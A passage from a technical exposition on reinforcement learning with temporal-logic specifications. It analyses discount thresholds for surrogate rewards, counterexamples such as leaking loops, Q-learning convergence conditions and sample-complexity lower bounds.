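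To keep each term below δ/3, the user needs 1 − γ_B below δ/(3m′) and then 1 − γ below about δ²/(9m′n). The effective horizon, the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps over which rewards still count, must therefore grow in proportion to m′n/δ². In the sink scheme, 1/(1 − ζ) only needs to exceed f_max/δ.

### A loop that leaks

In a variant of the ledge example, a jump reaches the shelter with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. Policy A guesses "always a" and waits on the ledge. It repeats an accepting transition, but each step has probability p of failure, so its satisfaction probability is zero. Policy B jumps and, if it lands in the shelter, guesses "always b". Its satisfaction probability is 0.5, so the gap between the two policies is also 0.5.

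B has a surrogate value of 0.5 at every ζ. The value of A is (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − p)), as for waiting in the previous section. With p = 0.001 and ζ = 0.99, this is 0.01/0.01099, or about 0.910. An agent that maximised the surrogate reward perfectly would therefore choose the policy that is certain to fail. Setting the value of A below 0.5 and solving for ζ gives

ζ > 1/(1 + p).

| Leak p | Value of A at ζ = 0.99 | Value of A at ζ = 0.9999 | B is ahead when ζ exceeds | Sufficient value from the proof, 1 − δ/f_max |
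|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.010 | 0.990099 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.910 | 0.091 | 0.999001 | 0.9995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.50003 | 0.99990001 | 0.99995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.999999 | 0.9999995 |

The proof's condition is not very conservative here. It requires 1 − ζ to be about half the value that suffices for B, so δ/f_max gives the right order of magnitude. However, f_max is 1/p, and the agent is not given p. In a larger product, f_max is the maximum over all positional policies, so a single loop with a small exit probability is enough to make it large.

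No value of ζ below one works for every p. Whatever ζ the user picks, A comes out ahead whenever p is less than (1 − ζ)/ζ. The loss can also be much larger than 0.5. If B succeeds with probability b, the condition for B to be ahead becomes

ζ > 1 / (1 + p · b/(1 − b)).

For any b below one and any fixed ζ, a small enough leak puts A ahead. At ζ = 0.9999, for example, a leak of one in a million lets A beat a policy that succeeds with probability 0.99. So a fixed ζ cannot guarantee even a roughly good policy in every environment. This fits a general result of Alur and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as ruling out any translation from reachability to discounted rewards that preserves optimality or near-optimality.

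Accepting a slightly worse policy does remove one of the two unknowns. Let a and v be the satisfaction probability and surrogate value of a policy that maximises the surrogate reward. Then

a ≥ v − (1 − ζ) · f_max ≥ v* − (1 − ζ) · f_max ≥ a* − (1 − ζ) · f_max.

A user who wants a policy within ε of the best therefore needs only (1 − ζ) · f_max ≤ ε. The gap matters only for exact optimality. The user still has to know f_max or an upper bound on it, and a rare leak makes f_max large.

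### When certain success is possible

The threshold falls as B becomes more reliable. With p = 0.001, ζ must be above about 0.999 if B succeeds with probability 0.5, above 0.991 if it succeeds with probability 0.9, and above 0.910 if it succeeds with probability 0.99. The threshold is about 0.5 at a success probability of 0.999, and it vanishes at exactly one. Hahn and colleagues make an exception for this last case in their theorem, where every ζ between zero and one works if some policy satisfies the specification with probability one.

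The exception applies only when the probability of success is exactly one. Suppose p = 0.000001 and ζ = 0.99, which gives A a surrogate value of about 0.999901. B has a higher value than A if it succeeds with probability one. But if B succeeds with probability 0.9999, A's value is higher by about a millionth, so an exact maximiser chooses A, which never succeeds, over B, which almost always does.

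Even when B is certain to succeed and the satisfaction probabilities differ by 1, B's value in this example is only about 0.0001 higher than the other policy's. A learner has to estimate both values more accurately than that to tell the policies apart. The same difficulty explains why Q-learning needed a high ζ in the previous section's two-chain experiment, although the theorem allowed any ζ.

Whether guaranteed success is possible depends only on which transitions can occur, not on their exact probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues note that fast graph algorithms can find the states from which it is possible. A designer who knows the transition graph can therefore check whether the exception applies, but a model-free agent does not have the graph.

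The exception also limits what the original experiments could show about the threshold. In 19 of the 21 models Hahn and colleagues tested their method on, the best policy satisfies the specification with probability one. These models have no positive threshold, and ζ affects only how easily the learner can separate the policies. The other two models have maximum satisfaction probabilities of 0.5 and 0.823.

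### Slow loops and the second discount factor

The two-discount scheme has no such exception, because it can give a low value to a policy that is certain to succeed. Suppose policy C controls a robot on a long patrol. It visits an accepting state, takes 1,000 other steps, returns to the accepting state, and repeats this forever. Let γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, which are the values Bozkurt and colleagues used in their case studies. From the accepting state, C has the value

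(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γ¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99005) ≈ 0.504.

The lower bound that Bozkurt and colleagues prove is 0.503 in this case, which is almost exact. With the same discount factors, the leaking loop with p = 0.001 has a value of about 0.910. An agent that maximizes the surrogate reward and can choose between the two loops will therefore take the leaking loop, which fails with certainty, over the one that succeeds with certainty.

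The formulas for the two loops differ only in that the value of C contains γ¹⁰⁰⁰ where the value of A contains 1 − p. Discounting a round of 1,000 steps therefore has the same effect on the value as a leak with probability 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰ per round. At γ = 0.99999, this probability is about 0.00995, which is about ten times A's real leak probability of 0.001. Regardless of γ_B, C has the higher value only when γ¹⁰⁰⁰ exceeds 0.999, which requires γ to be above about 0.999999.

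Raising γ_B to 0.9999 without changing γ lowers the value of A to 0.091, but it also lowers the value of C to about 0.010. Policy B, which jumps and then stays in an accepting state half the time, keeps a value close to 0.5 and now has the highest value of the three. A user who raises γ_B to suppress leaking loops therefore has to raise γ much further to keep slow loops from losing their value.

For these three policies, the gap between C and B is 0.5, and m′ and n are both about 1,000. The sufficient condition above then allows γ_B = 0.9998 with γ = 0.99999995, an effective horizon of 20 million steps. These settings rank the policies correctly, with values of about 0.80 for C, 0.50 for B and 0.17 for A. The condition is cautious, but finding even these settings requires knowing both how slow the best policy is and how rarely the worst loop leaks.

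The sink and biased-discount schemes do not have this problem and give C the highest possible value at every ζ.

### How small the gap can be

Knowing f_max would be enough to choose ζ for a near-optimal policy, but finding the threshold for an exactly optimal policy also requires a lower bound on the gap. Palasamudram and colleagues prove such a bound for reachability objectives, in which success means reaching a target state. On a product MDP, the targets would be the accepting end components.

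Their bound assumes that all transition probabilities are fractions. For each state and action, take the smallest number that turns all the probabilities of that action's outcomes into integers when multiplied by it. The largest of these numbers over all states and actions is the transition complexity D. An action with outcome probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 contributes 2, and one with probabilities 999/1000 and 1/1000 contributes 1,000. If two deterministic positional policies have different values from some state, then those values differ by at least

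(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

The proof starts from the linear equations that determine a policy's value in each state. Multiplying each equation by a suitable number, at most D, makes its coefficients integers. Cramer's rule then expresses each value as a ratio of two determinants. Both are integers because the matrices have integer entries, so each value is a fraction whose denominator is at most (2D)^(|A||S|) · 2^|S|. Two unequal fractions with denominators q and q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′), which gives the bound. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state with a fixed value, since otherwise the equations may have several solutions.

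The robot on the ledge, without the automaton, is small enough to evaluate by hand. It has three states and two actions. The shelter is the target, and the pit is a terminal state with value zero. If p = 0.001, then D = 1,000 and the bound is 2000⁻¹² · 2⁻⁶, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴², but the true gap is 0.5. With f_max = 1,000, using the bound in place of the gap would require 1 − ζ to be less than about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Double-precision arithmetic would round this ζ to 1, because it has no number between about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and 1.

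Typical gaps are probably far larger than the worst case. Palasamudram and colleagues tested their learning algorithm, which tightens its tolerance in stages, on nine benchmark models. The median stage at which the learned policy's quality stopped changing was the second, when the tolerance was still 1/4. They take this as a sign that the effective gap is larger in practice than the bound suggests.

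Very small gaps do occur, however. If a decision matters only after ten independent events that each have probability 0.1, it changes the satisfaction probability from the initial state by at most 10⁻¹⁰. A user would hardly care about such a decision, but the theorem about exact optimality has to cover it.

A learner could not compute the bound in any case, because D depends on the transition probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues describe D as roughly 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability, though it can be larger. A leak of one in a thousand and a leak of one in a million therefore give different values of D. The bound replaces one unknown property of the environment with another. In their algorithm, the gap appears only in the proof, not as an input.

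### The same problem with average rewards

Such thresholds also occur with ordinary numerical rewards, when the user wants the highest long-run average reward per step but the algorithm maximises a discounted sum. For a fixed positional policy, the discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, again by Cramer's rule. The difference between two policies' values can therefore change sign only finitely many times as γ approaches one. After the last sign change, the ranking of policies stays the same, and a policy that is best from there on is called Blackwell optimal. Such a policy also has the highest average reward. The Blackwell discount factor is the value of γ above which every policy that maximises the discounted reward is Blackwell optimal.

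The leaking loop has an exact counterpart here. Suppose machine A earns 1 at every step but breaks down permanently with probability p per step, while machine B earns 0.5 at every step forever. The average reward of A is zero, since it eventually breaks down, and that of B is 0.5. Their discounted rewards are 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and 0.5/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − p)) for A and 0.5 for B.

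These are the surrogate values of the two policies on the ledge, with γ in place of ζ. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 1/(1 + p), the same as the threshold in the table above. It approaches one as the leak becomes rarer, so anyone who uses discounting to approximate an infinite horizon has this problem, with or without a temporal specification.

The second counterexample of Hahn and colleagues shows that a reward can be incorrect for a temporal specification even when the discount factor is above the Blackwell value. They also used Blackwell's result to restate the claim of Sadigh and colleagues in terms of average rewards before refuting it. For the sink and two-discount rewards, a discount factor above the threshold does lead to the right policy. In all these cases, finding the threshold requires knowledge of the environment.

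### Attempts to give a formula

The main guarantee in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2025 Oxford thesis, is still an existence result. For a finite environment, there exist an upper bound U on the rewards and a discount factor γ for which every optimal policy for the surrogate reward is optimal for the specification. The reward scheme generalises the two-discount scheme by letting the reward at an accepting step depend on the number of accepting steps so far. With a constant reward, U plays the role of 1 − γ_B.

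The proof sketch goes further and proposes formulas for both parameters. Let C be the expected number of accepting states visited before a failing run is trapped, F the expected number of other states visited before a successful run reaches its accepting component, and N the expected number of steps between accepting visits inside that component. The formulas are

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + F).

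In the thesis's example, a robot can follow a corridor of accepting cells to a dead end or try a gate that opens only some of the time. Here C and F are at most about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. In experiments on this example, raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 made the learner miss the optimal policy, while stricter values of U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did no harm. One would expect this pattern from a threshold on each parameter.

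As a general rule, however, the formula for U cannot be right, because it leaves out the satisfaction gap. In the leaking loop, C is 1/p, so the formula gives U = p. With a constant reward, the value of A is then

p/(1 − (1 − p)²) = 1/(2 − p),

which is slightly more than one half for every p. Policy B, with a satisfaction probability of 0.5, has a value of at most 0.5 and loses. If B succeeded with probability 0.3, it would lose by a wide margin. The reward bound has to shrink with the gap as well as with C. The existence theorem itself does not depend on this formula.

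For users who know the number of states |S| and the smallest non-zero probability p_min, the thesis also proposes bounds of |S|/p_min for C and F, and |S| for N. These bounds are too small for the quantities as the proof sketch describes them. One counterexample is a chain of three states followed by a pit, in which each step moves forward with probability 0.1 and back to the start with probability 0.9. If every step before the pit is accepting, the expected number of accepting steps is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110, but |S|/p_min is only 40. The bound on N fails for a loop of two states if the agent stays in the non-accepting state with probability 0.999 at each step. The agent then spends 1,000 steps there on average, although |S| is 2.

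A correct bound on C has to allow for this repeated falling back. From any state of a finite Markov chain, some path of at most |S| − 1 steps leads to a component that the run never leaves, and the chain follows that path with probability at least p_min^(|S| − 1). The expected number of steps before the run settles, and so the expected number of accepting steps, is therefore at most

(|S| − 1)/p_min^(|S| − 1).

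For the chain, this gives 3,000, above 1,110. Someone who knows p_min and the size of the product can use this bound in place of f_max to choose a ζ that guarantees a policy within ε of the best. For the twelve-state product of the ledge, with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the bound requires 1 − ζ to be at most about 9 × 10⁻³⁶. The true f_max is 1,000, so 1 − ζ = 0.0001 would be enough.

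## What Q-learning's convergence theorem adds

Above the discount threshold, any policy that maximises the surrogate reward exactly is also optimal for the specification. But a model-free agent has only a table of estimates, so it cannot maximise the reward exactly. Q-learning's convergence theorem guarantees that, for a fixed discount factor below one, the table converges to the surrogate's optimal values as experience grows without bound. This holds for any discounted reward, whether or not the discount factor is above the threshold.

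### The theorem and its proof

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores each value separately. Two later proofs, by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and by Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, use the theory of solving equations from noisy samples. In the version of Jaakkola and colleagues, the conditions are:

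- There are finitely many states and actions.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes α add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- The rewards have bounded variance.
- The discount factor is below one. If it equals one, every policy must reach a terminal state with probability one and incur no further costs there.

A state-action pair's step size counts as zero whenever the agent updates a different pair, so the second condition also requires the agent to visit every pair infinitely often. A finite product MDP with a surrogate reward meets the first and third conditions automatically.

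The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which the optimal values satisfy:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. Suppose every entry of a table is within D of its optimal value. Then the maximum in each next state is also within D of its correct value, and so is the average over next states. Multiplying by γ reduces this error to at most γD. A full sweep, which recomputes every entry from the right-hand side, therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The equation also has only one solution, because a sweep would have to leave two different solutions unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible.

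*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error after k sweeps by γᵏ times the initial error. At γ = 0.99999, this bound takes about 460,000 sweeps to fall to a hundredth of the initial error, even for an algorithm that knows all the transition probabilities.

Q-learning doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it replaces the sum over next states with the value of one sampled next state. The sample has the right average but adds noise, which shrinking step sizes remove over time. Tsitsiklis's proof shows in stages that the errors go to zero. If all errors are below D from some time on, they are below a fixed fraction of D from some later time on, and the argument then repeats with the smaller bound. The proof shows that each stage ends but not when, and the time differs between training runs, so the theorem gives only an asymptotic guarantee.

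The classical theorem uses a single discount factor, but the argument also covers the two-discount scheme because a sweep multiplies errors by at most γ_B in accepting states and γ elsewhere, both below one. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore rely on the theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues. The sink and biased-discount schemes leave most steps undiscounted, so the theorem does not cover them in general.

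### Trying every action forever

The state-action pairs that the agent must keep visiting include the silent moves and the actions available after a wrong guess. Because the agent cannot undo a guess within an episode, it needs infinitely many episodes to keep visiting them all.

The agent must also keep exploring. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent always takes the action with the largest entry, waiting when there is a tie. If waiting never earns anything, the agent never tries to jump, and the entry for jumping stays at zero. Exploration that fades too quickly fails in a similar way. If the agent tries a random action with probability 1/n² on its nth visit to a state, the expected number of random actions there is only about 1.64, and with probability one they eventually stop. A probability of 1/n falls slowly enough that the random actions continue forever.

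The theorem requires every state-action pair to be visited infinitely often, but it holds however rare those visits are. If an agent must make ten correct choices between two actions to reach a state, random exploration gets it there about once in 1,000 episodes. With thirty such choices, it gets there about once in a billion episodes.

Q-learning learns about the best policy even while the agent explores, because its update uses the best next action, whichever action the agent takes. Singh and colleagues call such algorithms off-policy and note that they can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control. The guarantee therefore applies to the policy read from the table, not to the agent's behaviour during training. On a ledge with p = 0, taking ε1 and waiting forever satisfies the specification with certainty, but an agent that keeps exploring with a fixed probability will eventually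 jump and break its commitment to "always a".

### Step sizes that shrink, but not too fast

The two step-size conditions prevent opposite failures. If the steps shrink too fast, the table's entries stop changing before they reach the right values. With α = 1/(n + 1)² at the nth update of an entry, the starting value keeps a weight of (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which never falls below one half. So if an action is worth zero but its entry starts at one, the entry stays above 0.5 forever. If the step sizes add up to infinity, this weight goes to zero.

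If the steps do not shrink, the noise never averages out. When the robot jumps, it lands in a state worth about one with probability 0.8 and in a state worth zero otherwise. With a constant α, the estimate for jumping settles into random fluctuations around 0.8 with a standard deviation of

0.4 · √(α/(2 − α)).

This is about 0.09 for α = 0.1 and about 0.009 for α = 0.001. At α = 0.1, the estimated ranking of the jump and an action worth 0.75 would keep switching, however long training lasted. Bozkurt and colleagues saw errors of this kind in two cells of their grid, where the return is one with probability 0.8 and zero otherwise, and attribute them to this variance. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both conditions, as do 1/n^ω for any ω between one half and one.

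### What a neural network changes

Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires a separate entry for each value, so it does not cover neural networks, where changing the weights to correct one value also changes others. Even an approximation with a single weight w can fail to converge for this reason.

Suppose two states have estimated values w and 2w. The first leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The usual update moves w in proportion to the estimation error and to how strongly the estimate depends on w. An update in the first state changes w by α(2γ − 1)w, and one in the second changes it by −4α(1 − γ)w. If the agent updates both equally often, each pair of updates changes w by about

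α(6γ − 5)w.

For any γ above 5/6, a non-zero w therefore grows without bound, even if the agent visits both states forever and the step sizes satisfy the theorem's conditions. Values stored in a table would converge to zero in both states. Networks often work in practice, but this theorem does not explain why. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes as an open problem how to obtain guarantees for LTL objectives in continuous state and action spaces.

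### Many solutions at discount one

Setting γ to one in the two-discount scheme, as several later papers do, stops it from undervaluing slow but successful policies. But the Bellman equation may then have many solutions. One of them assigns the value one to every action in every state. In an accepting state, the right-hand side is (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · 1 = 1, and elsewhere it is the largest next value, which is also one. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if Q-learning starts from this table, it can never lower any entry, just as it cannot in the pit.

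*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. From the first state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state, and the agent can't leave either one. The accepting state has value 1, but the Bellman equation for the rejecting state is V = V, so any number solves it. If that number is 2, the agent prefers the action that leads to the rejecting state because its value is higher, even though that action is certain to fail.

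Their theorem identifies the correct solution for a fixed policy. It is the only solution when γ is below one, and the only solution that is zero in every rejecting component when γ equals one. To see why the zero condition is enough, suppose first that there are no rejecting components. The run then keeps returning to accepting states, so ignoring the steps between them gives a smaller chain in which every step has discount γ_B. That chain's equation has only one solution, with the value one everywhere. If there are rejecting components, fixing their values at zero also determines the values of the states that lead to them.

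A model-free agent does not know which states belong to rejecting components. For a fixed policy, however, it can start the whole table at zero, because the values in these components then never change. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that full sweeps from zero converge to the correct values even at γ = 1. Undiscounted steps do not shrink the error, but the run has some chance of soon reaching an accepting state, where γ_B does. If n is the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting components and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability, then every n + 1 sweeps multiply the error by at most

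1 − (1 − γ_B) · p_minⁿ.

With γ_B = 0.99, p_min = 0.1 and n = 10, this factor is 1 − 10⁻¹², so the bound takes about 7.6 trillion sweeps to halve. Actual convergence can be much faster, but the guaranteed rate again depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Xuan and Wang left open whether the result extends to value iteration and Q-learning, where the policy changes during learning. A new policy can have a rejecting component in states whose values an earlier policy has already raised above zero. An example from their later work shows what can go wrong. In some state, the agent can either stay or gamble, and gambling leads to a target with probability 0.5 and to a dead end otherwise. The undiscounted equation for staying is

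Q(stay) = max(Q(stay), Q(gamble)),

which any number from 0.5 upwards solves.

Starting the Q-values at zero does not prevent this failure. With step sizes of 1/n, a successful first gamble raises Q(gamble) to one. If the agent then tries staying, Q(stay) becomes one as well. Further gambles bring Q(gamble) down towards 0.5, but Q(stay) cannot fall, because the value it is updated towards is never lower than its current value. The learned policy stays forever and never reaches the target.

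Even the correct values do not always determine a good policy. With γ = 1, taking ε2 has value one when the robot is in the shelter and the automaton is still in q0. Staying for another step also has value one, because the robot can take ε2 later. A policy that always breaks this tie in favour of staying never takes ε2, so it never succeeds in the product. With γ below one, taking ε2 has value γ and staying has value γ², so the tie disappears.

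The classical theorem allows a discount of one only when every policy reaches a terminal state, which is not the case in these problems. Tsitsiklis weakens that requirement, but his convergence theorems still need an equation with a single solution. A designer can safely fix values at zero in the automaton's "dead" state, since the automaton alone is enough to tell that no accepting transition can follow. But the designer cannot tell from the automaton that the robot is unable to leave the pit while the automaton is in q0. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* allows γ = 1 in its existence theorem, but that theorem concerns optimal policies, not whether Q-learning finds them.

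### An exact method for co-safe formulas

For co-safe formulas, such as F goal, learning at discount one is possible without the transition graph. A finite prefix of a run is enough to satisfy such a formula, so the agent only has to reach a target in the product. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, evaluate one policy at a time. They first learn its discounted values, which are zero exactly at the states from which the policy can never reach the target. They then fix the values of those states at zero and learn undiscounted values for the others.

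The method changes the policy only where another action is strictly better, so a tie cannot make the agent switch to staying forever. Every change improves the policy, and the number of policies is finite, so the method ends with an optimal one. The proof assumes that the policy and action values are exact when the method compares actions.

The experiment used a grid world designed to mislead a discounted learner. At γ = 0.95, a policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.675 has a discounted value of about 0.404, while the optimal policy, with a satisfaction probability of 0.780, has a discounted value of about 0.017. The method found a policy with the optimal probability after seven improvements, although it used a constant step size, which the convergence proof does not cover.

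The method still needs a cut-off that depends on the environment. An estimate may not be exactly zero even when the true value is, so the method treats any discounted value up to the cut-off as zero. The proof requires the cut-off to be below every positive discounted value. The experiment used 0.001. With γ = 0.95, a state from which the policy is certain to reach the target after 135 steps has a value just below 0.001, so the method would wrongly fix that value at zero.

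### The order of the two limits

The correctness argument for Q-learning with a surrogate reward involves two limits. At a fixed γ, the table converges to the surrogate's optimal values as the number of updates N goes to infinity. Then, as γ approaches one, those values converge to the satisfaction probabilities. The order matters, as the pit shows. Suppose the pit has a single entry, which starts at one. With a constant step size, which does no harm here because the pit has no noise, the entry after N updates is

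(1 − α(1 − γ))^N.

For any fixed γ below one, this entry goes to the correct value of zero as N grows, but for any fixed N it goes to one as γ approaches one. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99999, the entry is still about 0.90 after 100,000 updates. So for a fixed amount of training, moving γ closer to one can make the table worse, even though it makes the surrogate reward more accurate.

More training at a fixed γ does not correct a surrogate reward that ranks the policies wrongly. If γ is below the threshold, as in the leaking-loop example, Q-learning converges to the wrong policy.

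One could try to take both limits at once by raising γ during training. For the pit's entry to reach zero, the products α(1 − γ) must add up to infinity over all updates. With step sizes of 1/n, the sum is finite if 1 − γ shrinks like n^(−0.1), and the entry levels off above zero. If 1 − γ shrinks like 1/log n, the sum is infinite and the entry reaches zero in the limit. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the optimal values also change as γ rises, and the table's entries must track these changing values. Bozkurt and colleagues use fixed discount factors in their case studies, and the theorem they cite assumes a fixed discount factor, although Xuan and colleagues describe these discount factors as converging to one during training.

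### How fast Q-learning converges at a fixed discount

There are also finite-sample results for a fixed γ. In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) found that the convergence time grows polynomially in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) when the step sizes are 1/n^ω for ω between one half and one. With step sizes of 1/n, it can grow exponentially, and they give an example in which it does.

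The pit again shows the difference. The table gives the number of updates an entry takes to fall from one to one half.

| Step size at the nth update | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | about 7 × 10²⁹ | more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1/n^0.6 | about 4,300 | about 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | 100 | 100,000 |
| constant 0.1 | about 690 | about 690,000 |

The first three rows all satisfy the classical conditions, so the convergence theorem applies equally to them. The third row is 1/n rescaled to account for the effective horizon. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) analyses Q-learning with rescaled step sizes of this kind and finds a gap between standard Q-learning and the best model-based method.

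*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) measures that gap for synchronous Q-learning, which samples every state-action pair in each round. To bring every entry within η of the optimal value, it needs in the worst case about

|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ · η²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. The best possible method needs only the third power of the effective horizon. With the fourth power, moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

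This formula assumes one discount factor and rewards between zero and one, so it needs two adjustments for the two-discount scheme. The first replaces the smaller discount factor, γ_B, with a chance of ending the run. In an accepting state, the run continues with probability γ_B/γ and otherwise ends with no further reward, and the discount is γ either way. The average discount there is still γ_B, so the values do not change, but γ is now the only discount factor.

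The second adjustment is for the size of the rewards, which are at most 1 − γ_B. Dividing all rewards by 1 − γ_B puts them between zero and one, but it also divides the values by the same amount, so the accuracy η becomes η/(1 − γ_B). The bound is then

|S| · |A| · (1 − γ_B)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ · η²).

With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 and η = 0.01, this is about 10²⁰ samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With the same discount factors, Bozkurt and colleagues obtained an optimal policy in their first case study after 100,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each, or at most ten million steps. The bound is much larger partly because it covers problems whose values reach (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ), or 1,000, whereas the surrogate's values never exceed one.

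According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of sweeps needed for a given accuracy usually grows slightly faster than the effective horizon, because values grow with the horizon. The surrogate's values stay below one, so this extra growth disappears. The survey also shows that errors in the reward can still be multiplied by the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99999, an error of 0.00001 per step can change a value by as much as one.

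Small errors in the values can also cause a much larger loss in the policy. If every entry is within η of the optimal value, choosing the largest entry can lose up to 2η at each step, or 2η/(1 − γ) in total. In the shelter at γ = 0.99999, taking ε2 is worth only about 0.00001 more than staying. Errors of just over 0.000005 in opposite directions can reverse the ranking, and a policy that then stays forever has value zero. For this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, every entry must be accurate to within 0.0000005.

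Synchronous sampling also assumes that the agent can start from any state-action pair. An agent that learns from ordinary episodes may reach some pairs only once in a million steps, so each sample of such a pair takes about a million steps.

With synchronous sampling and a fixed γ, the bound does not depend on the transition probabilities, so Q-learning does have a finite-sample guarantee for the surrogate reward. The dependence returns when γ must be high enough for the specification. The sufficient condition for the two-discount scheme sets 1 − γ_B in proportion to δ/m′ and 1 − γ in proportion to δ²/(m′n), where δ is the satisfaction gap, m′ the expected time before a failing run settles and n the expected time between accepting visits. For small enough η, the number of samples per pair then grows in proportion to

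m′² · n⁴ / (δ⁶ · η²),

and the agent does not know m′, n or δ.

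## Why no finite number of samples covers every environment

Q-learning's sample requirement depends on unknown properties of the environment, and Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence for LTL in general. An LTL formula has a finite-sample guarantee across all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it.

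The theorem applies beyond Q-learning and discounting. It covers both model-based and model-free algorithms, even with unlimited computing time. It also covers an algorithm that can set a simulator to any state and sample any action there, whereas an ordinary agent has to reach that state first.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof begins with the objective F goal and two mirror-image environments. Each has a start state, a goal state and a trap state, and the agent cannot leave the goal or the trap. At the start it has two actions, and each leaves it there with probability 1 − p.

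- In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads to the trap with probability p.
- In the second environment, action 1 leads to the trap with probability p, and action 2 leads to the goal with probability p.

In both environments, an agent that keeps repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability one.

Every policy eventually leaves the start, and the action it leaves with is right in exactly one of the two environments. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to one. If ε is below one half, being ε-optimal in both environments would require both probabilities to exceed one half, so no policy can do it.

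Now suppose an algorithm takes N samples. Whichever action it tries at the start, it leaves with probability p, so with probability at least (1 − p)^N it never sees an exit. Without an exit, the same data are equally likely in both environments, and the algorithm returns the same policies with the same probabilities. In at least one environment, it then fails at least half the time. Its overall failure probability there is at least ½ · (1 − p)^N. To keep this at or below δ, which here is the failure probability again and not the satisfaction gap, the algorithm needs

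N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For small p, this is about ln(1/(2δ))/p.

| Exit probability p | Samples needed at δ = 0.1 | Samples needed at δ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 160 | about 2 |
| 0.001 | about 1,600 | about 20 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | about 20,000 |

With δ = 0.49, the algorithm only has to succeed with probability at least 0.51. Even then, the number of samples it needs grows without limit as p shrinks, so no single N works for every p.

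The bound is exact for this pair. An algorithm that knows it is in one of the two environments can wait for the first exit, which identifies the environment, and toss a fair coin if no exit occurs. This algorithm fails with probability exactly ½ · (1 − p)^N. It needs many samples only because exits are rare.

This problem does not depend on the discount threshold either. Some policy succeeds with certainty in both environments, so the optimal policies rank first in the sink scheme for every ζ between zero and one. Even with a correct ζ, a user would not know how many samples to take.

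### Every other non-finitary formula

Yang and colleagues extend the bound to all non-finitary formulas by changing the labels in the two environments. They look for an infinite sequence of labels that ends in a block repeated forever. The sequence is "uncommittable" if the formula accepts it, but switching to one particular continuation after any number of repetitions leads to rejection. It is also uncommittable in the reverse case, where the formula rejects the endless repetition but switching to a continuation always leads to acceptance.

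The specification for the ledge, (F G a) or (F G b), has an uncommittable sequence of the first kind. A run in which a holds forever satisfies it, but a run in which a holds for any finite number of steps and no label holds afterwards does not. In the pair of environments, the start and the goal have the label a, and the trap has no label. Apart from runs that never leave the start, which have probability zero, a run satisfies the specification exactly when it reaches the goal. Every policy therefore has the same satisfaction probability as for F goal, and the same lower bound holds. If the repeating block contains several labels, a loop of states replaces the start, and the agent can leave only at the end of each round.

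F goal is an example of the reverse case. A run satisfies this formula if it reaches the goal after any number of steps, and violates it only if it never reaches the goal.

The proof that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable sequence uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. If a run can reach an accepting loop and then move from it to a rejecting loop, circling the accepting loop forever gives an uncommittable sequence, because the run could have left for the rejecting loop after any number of rounds. If no accepting loop leads to a rejecting one, a run that enters an accepting loop can no longer fail, so a finite prefix is always enough to confirm success. Likewise, if no rejecting loop leads to an accepting one, a finite prefix is always enough to confirm failure. A formula with both properties is finitary, so every other formula has uncommittable sequences that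 are accepting, rejecting or both. Since this argument needs only the automaton, it also works for omega-regular objectives that LTL cannot express.

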